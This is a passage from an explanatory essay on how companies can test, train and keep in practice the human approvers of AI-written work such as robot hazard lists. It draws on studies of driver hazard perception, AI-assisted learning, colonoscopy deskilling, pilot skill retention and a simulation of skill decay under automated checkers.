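If 5 per cent of entries are wrong, the engineer's review is worthwhile only if *k* exceeds 2.7 for mechanics and 6.3 for dementia. An injury to a resident is far more than six times as bad as a false alarm, so even the engineer's poor review of the dementia entries would be better than none, provided the signature did not lead anyone else to check less carefully. A dementia nurse would probably be better still. If the AI improved until only one entry in 1,000 was wrong, *k* would have to exceed 333 for the engineer's review to be worthwhile. Some hazards would still meet that condition, but many would not.

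The other common reason for keeping an approver is to make someone responsible for the AI's entries. A manager can instead take responsibility for the decision to use the entries without approval and for the test results that support it. This is also fairer than holding an engineer responsible for errors that the company's test showed they could not catch.

The company should decide this separately for each class. If it issues low-risk entries without approval, a specialist should check a random sample afterwards, because otherwise nobody would notice if the AI got worse. Where an error could kill someone, a failed test is a reason to find a better approver, and to delay the robot if there is none.

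## How novices learn to recognise hazards when AI writes the first draft

A company that cannot find a good approver may have to train one. Suppose the robot company hires a junior safety engineer who has never written a hazard list and expects them to approve AI-written lists within two years. Earlier juniors learned by writing lists and having a senior colleague correct them. If the AI now writes every first draft, the new engineer may go from reading drafts to approving them without ever having written one.

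### How people learn to see a hazard coming

Since 2002, learner drivers in Great Britain have had to pass a hazard-perception test. They watch clips filmed from a driver's seat and click when they see a hazard developing, such as a pedestrian about to step out from behind a van. Each hazard is worth up to five points, with fewer points for later clicks. On tests like this, experienced drivers usually respond earlier than new ones, although some versions don't distinguish the two groups. Experienced drivers tend to look sooner at the places a hazard could come from, while a new driver may see the van and not expect anything behind it.

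Instructors can train this skill by stopping a driving clip just before the hazard appears and asking what will happen next. The trainee makes a prediction, then watches the rest. Novices who practise this way tend to do better on later tests, though there is less evidence that they crash less. In half a minute, the exercise provides the cue, the judgement and the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. Trainees probably learn much from their wrong predictions, because someone who only watches the clip to the end can easily believe they would have seen the pedestrian coming.

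Building workers face a task closer to the engineer's when researchers show them photographs of work in progress and count the hazards they name. Workers generally notice the risk of a fall or a moving vehicle more readily than that of a chemical or a pressurised line, and years on site do not reliably correct this. Some training courses teach workers to go through a list of energy sources, such as gravity, motion, electricity and pressure, and ask where each is present, which helps them find more hazards. The list prompts recall much as HAZOP's guidewords do, but only for the categories on it. It would lead a junior robot engineer to the moving arm, but not to a resident who doesn't understand the alarm, because that hazard doesn't come from an energy source.

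Experience also helped in the experiment with silent defects in Python code, but that result doesn't show how the advanced programmers learned to find the defects, or whether they could have learned this with an AI agent writing the code.

### Learning a programming library with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less from a task when AI helps them do it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and had to handle missing ones. Half could use an AI assistant that had access to their code and would write a complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone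 took a quiz without AI.

More than half of these people had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were new to the library but not to programming. An engineer who moves from factory robots to elder care is in a similar position.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. The paper reports this as 17 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. If the AI had made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one experiment in a hundred. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

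The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result. Their explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. If that is right, the assistant removed the part of the task that trains people to notice when something is wrong, which is the skill an approver needs.

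People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted them into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
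| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group without AI averaged 67 per cent. The people who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as those without an assistant, and took only a few minutes longer than the people who delegated everything.

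This table is weak evidence for how people should use the assistant, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Those who delegated may have been less curious or less able to begin with, and those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later.

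Participants used the assistant through a chat window, so they at least had to think about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which require fewer questions from the user. Agents have since become the normal way to write code with AI, so the loss may now be greater than the experiment measured.

### Inspecting documents with ChatGPT

Finding flaws in a written document is closer to approving a hazard list than programming is. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering undergraduates in Florence to look for nine kinds of flaw in requirements, the statements of what a piece of software must do. Some flaws were in the wording, such as "user-friendly", which means different things to different people. Others were contradictions between two requirements.

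After an introductory lesson, the students inspected 40 requirements for one video game and, a week later, 39 for another. Half used ChatGPT in the first session and the other half in the second. Broccia and colleagues scored the students with F1, a measure that rises as they find more real flaws and falls as they mark more sound requirements as flawed.

Students scored about 8 per cent lower with ChatGPT than without it. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the true drop may be smaller or zero. ChatGPT did not save significant time, and it made almost no difference to how well students judged whether a flaw they had found was harmful.

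Students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12 per cent between the two sessions, while those who began with it improved by about 7 per cent (6 per cent in the paper's summary). Broccia and colleagues suggest that relying on the AI early cut short the thinking through which beginners learn how to inspect a document.

That explanation is plausible, but the study's design makes it hard to confirm. The students who began without ChatGPT had it in the second session, while the others had it only in the first. If ChatGPT lowers scores, the students who lost it should have improved more. The reported gains come from a statistical model that holds ChatGPT use constant, but with two groups and two sessions, there are only four averages for separating the effect of the AI from the effect of the order. Having everyone inspect a third document without AI would have shown much more clearly what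 each group had learned.

The students used models from May 2025. A newer model would probably find more of the flaws, which could raise scores with AI above those without it. The students would not necessarily learn more, though, because a better assistant leaves a beginner with fewer mistakes to notice.

### Does reviewing a draft teach what writing one teaches?

Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that reviewing depends on skills that people acquire by drafting. An experienced lawyer once left out a controlling precedent and somebody corrected her, so she notices when an AI-written memorandum leaves one out. A junior who has only reviewed drafts has no such memory. AI improves the weakest practitioners' work most, so the junior's work may still look good, and the missing skills may go unnoticed until the junior has to work without AI.

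A junior engineer could review twenty hazard lists in the time it takes to write one, and people do learn from good examples. But reviewing gives them practice at judging entries that are already there, which should help with errors of commission. To notice an omission, an approver has to think of hazards without a prompt, which juniors practise when they write a list themselves. A trainee who only reviews could therefore become quite good at spotting a wrong severity rating but remain poor at noticing that dementia is missing.

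The longest relevant experiment is more encouraging than Cline's argument would suggest. Autor et al. (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a trial in which some lawyers drafted and critiqued patent claims with a specialised AI tool while others worked as usual. The newsletter The Signal reports that 133 lawyers from 11 American firms took part for three months. In a later task without AI, the lawyers who had used the tool outperformed the others by 0.32 standard deviations, a modest but useful gain.

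Senior lawyers accounted for that advantage. Yao (2026) recounts in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that junior lawyers who had used the tool were on average no better than juniors who had not, but more of them did well and more did badly. The researchers interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others. An employer who looked only at the average would conclude that the tool had no effect on juniors, and would miss the ones who had fallen behind.

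In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes an experiment in which law students who used AI to synthesise legal materials were later better at applying the rules without it. The result surprised the researchers. The AI had apparently helped the students understand the rules. Understanding rules is useful, but it is a different skill from extracting them from new cases or noticing that an AI has extracted them wrongly.

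None of these experiments tested whether trainees who only reviewed AI drafts caught errors as well as trainees who wrote their own. The closest to reviewers in Shen and Tamkin's data were two programmers who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. They scored 86 per cent, the best result, but two people are too few to draw a conclusion from. Until somebody runs the comparison, it seems safer to have trainees write some lists themselves, because the possible loss is large and the practice takes a few weeks of a junior's time.

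### Where future approvers come from

Writing routine hazard lists was never very valuable in itself, but it covered the cost of training beginners. If an AI system writes the lists more cheaply, a company saves a salary immediately, but years later the whole industry is short of people who can approve them.

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares cutting junior training to overgrazing. Each herder gains by adding another cow to the common pasture, but everyone bears the damage. A firm that stops training juniors can still hire experts trained by its competitors, and it has lower costs than they do. The damage is harder to see than overgrazing because today's experts go on catching errors until they retire. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this loss of junior training the "Missing Junior Loop". Cao (2026), in *Generative Models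 Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, adds that as evaluators become scarcer, each check costs more, so organisations will check less.

These arguments are theoretical, and Lovett says that the loss of expertise across a profession is a prediction that no one has yet observed. The prediction also assumes that AI systems will still need expert oversight when today's juniors reach mid-career. If they don't, having fewer approvers will matter less.

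Juniors who do have jobs may be learning differently. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers, most of whom said they learned less deeply with AI than they would have by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, because the AI answered those questions. They still asked seniors about project conventions, business rules and overall system design. That might be a better use of seniors' time, unless seniors relied on the smaller questions to find out what juniors had misunderstood.

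The best-known employment figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses data from the payroll company ADP to follow several million American workers and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. An earlier version, with data up to September 2025, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to others, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Many people still quote this figure, but the August 2026 version replaces it with a simpler one.

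Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, as one would expect from the supply argument.

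Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, think the cause is mainly interest rates. *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) shows that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, as the US Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Advertisements for junior and senior posts then fell roughly in parallel. The paper also shows how a general hiring freeze can appear to single out young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces them, while older groups stay the same size.

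This is a good objection to the timing of the early figures but a less convincing one for the later figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. When they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated fall in the most exposed occupations, compared with the least exposed, stayed at 18 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not fully capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

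The gap is almost the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. This counts against two other explanations, which apply mainly to technology jobs. One is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. The other is that a 2022 change in US tax law discouraged hiring, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid it. The most exposed occupations did boom during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had already fallen back to about their earlier relative position, and they have since dropped about 17 more points.

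Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point fall shrank to 9 points. Perhaps something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling or a weak market for office jobs. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The gap from 2022 to 2024 was also much smaller in a national survey, the American Community Survey (about 2 points), than in the ADP data (13 points). The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

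A graduate nobody hired in 2024 gained no experience that year, whether the reason was AI or interest rates, so the cause matters less for the supply of approvers than for economic policy. If interest rates were the cause, though, hiring should recover as they fall, but it may not if AI has replaced the work.

Employment figures also don't measure what newly hired juniors have learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) observes that data on AI use mostly record people using skills they already have, while experiments that measure learning are too small to represent the workforce. Nobody has measured whether today's juniors are worse at catching errors than their predecessors were.

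### More practice than the job provides

Ordinary work was often a poor way to learn about hazards, although the supply argument assumes it was a good one. An engineer who wrote ten lists a year under the old system might never have learned which of them were incomplete. Airlines stage engine failures in a simulator rather than waiting for pilots to meet one in flight, so a pilot can get it wrong, find out immediately and try again. In this kind of training, which psychologists call deliberate practice, trainees repeatedly attempt something just beyond their present ability and get prompt feedback on each attempt. They can learn more from a week of it than from years of uneventful routine.

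Catalini and colleagues expect AI-generated practice to help people master skills faster, and they want policymakers to widen access to it. There is a precedent in chess, where training with computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players, according to research that Yao summarises. The computer played the opponent, so the players still had to choose their own moves.

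Yao also describes an experiment that compared two forms of AI help in high-school mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got practice grades 48 per cent higher, but did 17 per cent worse in an exam without AI. Pupils whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice but showed no such loss in the exam, apparently because the hints left them something to work out.

Research on calculators gives another reason not to assume the worst. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' skills. The paper also suggests that AI might be different, because pupils using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can make that decision for them.

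Yao's own study suggests that people differ in how they use this freedom. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study relies on signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick rounds of debugging. Ordinary users who showed these signs more strongly improved somewhat more slowly. Among users who had recently started and went on to reach a major in-person contest that bans AI, a larger shift towards these signs went with slightly better team results. One interpretation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, screened out people who had used it instead of practising, leaving those who had used it to practise. Yao could not distinguish the two groups from their practice records alone.

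An AI system could describe a hundred homes to the junior engineer, each with a hazard hidden in the description, and respond to every answer within seconds. The junior would meet more cases in an afternoon than in a year of ordinary work. But a model that leaves dementia out of its hazard lists may also leave it out of its exercises and answer key, and would then mark an incomplete answer as complete. The hazards and correct answers should therefore come from people with experience of the setting or from records of real incidents. The AI can vary the rooms, the residents and the robot's task so that the junior learns the pattern rather than one story.

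### A training sequence for the robot company

The junior should start by writing hazard lists without AI. A full analysis might take 40 hours, so the company could choose one small function at a time, such as helping a resident out of a chair, and allow two or three hours for it. For each hazard, the junior writes down how severe it is and why, and how they could check whether they are right. They should spend some days in a care home before writing the first list, because otherwise they will have little experience to draw on beyond factory robots.

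The junior lists the hazards first, and only then sees the AI's list for the same function and a third list by a senior engineer and a dementia nurse. The third list is essential because comparing the first two cannot reveal hazards that both missed. Suppose the two specialists identified 60 real hazards, of which the junior found 24 and the AI found 39.

| Who found the hazard | Number | What the junior can learn from it |
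|---|---|---|
| Junior and AI | 18 | Little that is new |
| AI only | 21 | Which kinds of hazard they tend to forget |
| Junior only | 6 | That a fluent draft can be incomplete |
| Neither | 15 | What neither their own experience nor the AI's draft covers |

The junior should explain each miss before anyone corrects it. If most of the 21 are mechanical, more practice on mechanisms will probably help. If most of the 15 concern residents' behaviour, the junior needs more time with residents. The junior should also review the six hazards that only they found, since people who have seen the AI miss a real hazard may be more willing to doubt it later. At this point the junior can also question the AI about its entries, as the more successful learners in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did. The junior should ask why a hazard arises, but rewrite the list themselves.

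Specialists can be wrong as well, so the next stage uses real failures. The company takes an incident from its own records, or from a care home or another manufacturer willing to share one, and removes the ending. The junior reads what the robot was doing and who was in the room, predicts what went wrong, and then reads what happened. This works like the drivers' exercise in which the clip stops before the hazard. The company should include some cases where nothing went wrong, or the junior will learn to predict disaster every time. A new kind of robot will have few incidents at first, but reports about hoists, wheelchairs and alarms in care homes can show many of the same patterns of human behaviour.

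In the final stage, the junior reviews real AI drafts alongside a senior approver. Each records a decision separately, and only the senior's takes effect. They discuss every disagreement the same day, while the junior still remembers the reasons. Some drafts contain planted errors, including deleted hazards. The junior also takes an occasional test with no draft, to check whether they can find hazards themselves rather than only correct a list.

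The junior can start signing alone for one class of error at a time, after passing the same test as any other approver. They may qualify for stopping distances within a year but never for dementia. If so, the nurse will keep approving the dementia entries, and the junior will at least have learned in training when to ask her.

Teaching a junior to find hazards without AI takes several months of the junior's work and a good deal of specialists' time, and a competitor could then hire the junior away. A company has little reason to do this if its rivals don't. The assessment body could change that by asking every manufacturer for evidence of how its approvers learned to find hazards without AI, and by refusing signatures from anyone who has only reviewed AI drafts.

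## Keeping experienced approvers in practice

The senior engineer who corrects a junior's hazard lists learned the work before AI did any of it. If that engineer now spends most days reading AI drafts, their ability to find hazards may fade. Nobody would notice while the AI worked well, because the finished lists would still look good. Bainbridge raised this concern about plant operators in 1983, and the best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy.

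### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tracked this rate at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

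In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

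If nothing else changed, doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, but these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

### Why lost skill may not be the cause

Budzyń and colleagues' observational study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could have caused the drop. One large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme. This left the centres with spare capacity, and they took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

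The drop may have occurred because the new patients were less likely to have adenomas, or because busier doctors looked less carefully. It remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination or how long the doctors spent looking.

In the same three months, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the 28.4 per cent found before it was introduced. In randomised trials, AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average, so it should have offset a loss of unaided skill of this size. Detection fell both with and without AI, which suggests that the patients or the workload had changed. Doctors may also have begun to search less carefully whether the AI was on or off, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

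Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to seeing a box appear around each growth might wait for the box even when the AI is off. This habit might disappear within days, whereas recovering a lost skill would take retraining.

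In a published letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduling work with the AI switched off and recording performance with and without it separately. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

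### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that withdrew the AI after a period of use. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

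| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it.

The evidence that the experienced doctors did not get worse is weaker than it looks. Their final rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 23 and 31 per cent, so it could have dropped by five points. The AI also made no significant difference to these doctors while they had it. They may never have relied on it much, in which case they had little reason to get worse.

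Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, reports on a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. As in Poland, its doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period, but their detection without it did not decline, and those who already found many adenomas improved.

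Doctors can improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team accepts that studies of this question differ too much in length, participants and method to support definite conclusions. So far, one of these three studies has found a decline, and that decline has a plausible alternative explanation. Employers should treat fading skill as a risk worth measuring, not as something that has already happened.

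### What pilots keep and what they lose

Pilots have worked with capable automation for much longer than doctors have. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well pilots could still fly without it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator under three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, which computes where to steer.

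The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work". The researchers concluded that how well pilots retain these mental skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged while the automation is flying.

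Approving a hazard list is almost entirely mental work, so the pilots' weaker results are more relevant here. An engineer who reads AI drafts all year might still calculate a stopping distance easily but become slower to imagine what a resident could do next.

Other research links pilots' manual flying skill to recent practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precision approach by hand than total flying experience or time since flight school. A 2010 simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues also found that manual handling was related to recent flying.

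This seems to conflict with Casner and colleagues' finding that pilots kept their manual control skills without much practice. The studies may have used different standards. A pilot can avoid serious deviations and still fly less precisely than a colleague who practises. The link with recent practice is also only a correlation, and pilots who enjoy flying by hand may both practise more and fly better. Still, the link gives companies another reason to ask what a potential approver has done recently, as well as how many years they have served.

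### How a better checker can weaken the fallback

Suppose the robot company adds a second AI system that checks every draft hazard list before the engineer reads it. Gan and Gan model how the engineer's skill changes as such a checker improves.

The model begins with the evidence about whether an entry is wrong. Some of it is available to anyone without special training, some comes from the engineer's trained skill, and the rest comes from the checker. Gan and Gan measure all three in units of the squared sensitivity index, d′², because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale:

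d′² = baseline + skill + checker.

Skill then fades unless the company maintains it. In their illustration, 15 per cent disappears in each period. Practice and training add skill, but the addition counts only from the next period:

skill next period = 0.85 × skill now + skill gained from practice and training.

Approvers practice by doing some of the work by hand, which is slower than leaving it to the AI. The company therefore decides how much practice and training to provide by weighing the time they take against the harm from missed errors.

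A better checker makes training less worthwhile, because extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty. Suppose the company could train an engineer from a skill of 1 to a skill of 2. With the baseline of 0.25 and the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in Gan and Gan's illustration, the formula gives an increase in the catch rate from 30 to 44 per cent with no checker, from 59 to 68 per cent with the weakest of their three checkers, and from 99.4 to 99.6 per cent with the strongest. The company therefore has little reason to pay for the training as long as the strongest checker works.

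Gan and Gan then simulate a failure of the checker after a long period in which it has worked.

| Checker | Share of practice kept | Skill | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

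These figures are simulated, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. In the simulation, the company with the strongest checker stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, its staff miss 78.5 per cent of errors, close to the 87.4 per cent for people without the specialised training. They recover most of their skill within ten periods, but by then the company may have approved many bad lists.

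The simulated company bears all the harm from its errors and accounts for the fading of skill. Averaged over periods with and without a working checker, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the company with the weakest checker. But while the checker is down, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the other company. A company that bears less of the harm has even less reason to maintain skill. With the intermediate checker, a company that bears 30 per cent of the harm catches 23 per cent of errors at the start of a failure, compared with 50 per cent for one that bears all of it.

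Gan and Gan chose the model's values for illustration. They assume, for example, that the checker is down a fifth of the time, far more than most companies would tolerate. If failures were rarer, a company minimising its expected costs would have less reason to keep people in practice, so the weakness could be worse when a failure happened.

The result also depends on the checker substituting for skill. If only an expert can interpret its warnings, a better checker could make expertise more valuable. The model leaves out automation bias, so it assumes people use a working checker's evidence correctly. The general argument is still persuasive, because an employer who sees no difference in the finished work has little reason to pay for practice.

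A company can use the strongest checker and still protect itself by setting a minimum level of skill for its approvers. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors if the checker fails. This minimum adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because companies using them already keep enough skill. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15 per cent and brings the cost per period to 0.81, compared with 1.20 for the intermediate checker and 1.84 for the weakest. On these figures, the company should buy the strongest checker and spend part of the saving on practice.

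### How much skill to hold in reserve

If a company retrains its engineer only after the checker fails, the engineer's skill will keep fading until the training takes effect.

Suppose the company needs a skill of 1, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and would have to wait four periods before new training counted. The engineer then has to handle the period in which the failure begins and the next three without help from the training. Starting at exactly 1, skill would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, which is below the requirement in every period after the first. To finish at 1, the engineer has to start at

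1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

From there, skill falls to 1.235, then 1.111, then 1. The engineer needs a starting skill of at least *R* / *q*^(*L* − 1), where *R* is the required skill, *q* is the share that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before new training counts. With a wait of eight periods instead of four, the engineer would need a starting skill of about 2.09.

Training the company has already scheduled reduces the reserve needed. If a refresher course will add 0.1 in the last of the four periods, a starting skill of 1.235 is enough. The engineer may also regain skill by checking lists by hand during the failure, which the simple calculation ignores. Nobody knows the true rate of skill loss for hazard analysis, so the 10 per cent is only an example.

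The reserve is easier to understand as a catch rate. The engineer tested earlier on planted errors caught 70 per cent of the mechanical ones and rejected 10 per cent of the clean entries, which gives a d′ of 1.81. If the company wants the engineer to perform at least this well throughout a four-quarter failure, the engineer needs a d′ of about 2.09 when the failure begins, assuming the same loss and delay and Gan and Gan's baseline of 0.25. At the same false-alarm rate, that means catching 79 per cent of errors. An engineer who only just meets the company's standard when the failure begins would fall below it before retraining could help.

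One test with 100 planted errors and 100 clean entries cannot reliably distinguish these two levels, because the gap of 0.28 is barely larger than the standard error. To estimate how fast skill fades, the company would have to combine several engineers' results or repeat the test over a longer period, and record how much unaided work each person did between tests. It should use new cases every time, because repeated cases would measure memory of the test.

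### What practice rules count

Some industries require recent practice by law. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days to fly passengers.

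Requiring a set amount of practice does not ensure that people practise the right skills. Making three landings every 90 days does little for a pilot's ability to keep track of position without a map, the kind of skill Casner and colleagues found to be weak. Regulators can also encourage practice without checking whether it happens. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations, but government auditors reported in 2016 that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

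Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three parts of the reactor rules for people who check AI output. Approvers would do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular unaided tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. Each organisation would base that minimum on how well approvers need to detect errors, rather than on hours. Approving AI drafts would not count towards it.

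The robot engineer could practice with the junior's exercise, writing a hazard list for one small function before opening the AI's draft and then having a specialist point out what the list missed. The company might start with one list a month and an unaided test twice a year. These numbers are guesses, and the company should raise them if test results fall or lower them if results stay steady with less practice. It should count the lists separately for each class of error the engineer signs for, because listing motor hazards doesn't give the engineer practice at judging how an arm could trap a hand.

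Practising with the AI switched off can put people at risk. If AI adds eight percentage points to adenoma detection, about eight of every 100 patients a doctor examines without it go home with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Writing a hazard list before reading the AI's avoids this risk, because the company still uses both lists. Judging before seeing the AI's answer can therefore be worthwhile as practice even where it does not improve the immediate decision. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, but someone would have to check whether skill at watching recordings carries over to real patients.

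The dementia nurse doesn't need special exercises to stay in practice while she still works on a ward, because she sees how residents behave every week. If the company hired her full-time to approve AI-written lists, she would gradually get out of practice at the work that made her useful. The company would do better to employ her for a few days a month while she keeps her ward job.

### When keeping the skill is wasteful

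Practice takes time that skilled people could spend on something else. If an AI system is better than they are and hardly ever fails, keeping up their unaided skill may not be worth that time. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilots, and few people would want accountants to practise long division regularly. The Norwegian and Japanese results strengthen this objection because they suggest that the loss of skill may be small or may not happen.

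The objection is convincing for work that no longer needs an approver, such as low-risk entries that the company issues without review, but less so for an approver whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. A system can have an excellent record on ordinary homes and still fail in an unusual one, which is when the approver's own skill matters most. But a company does not always need human skill to catch such failures, and Gan and Gan discuss several alternatives.

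The company could keep a second checker. In the simulation, the company with the strongest checker catches 21.5 per cent of errors when that checker first fails. By the same formula, a backup as informative as the simulation's weakest checker would raise that to about 53 per cent. This assumes that the backup still works when the main checker fails, and that its evidence is independent of what people can see for themselves. Shi and colleagues found that two AI models often make the same mistakes, and Gan and Gan warn that a reviewer and a second model may rely on the same faulty reference material. A backup from another supplier may help, but the company should test whether it catches errors that the main checker misses.

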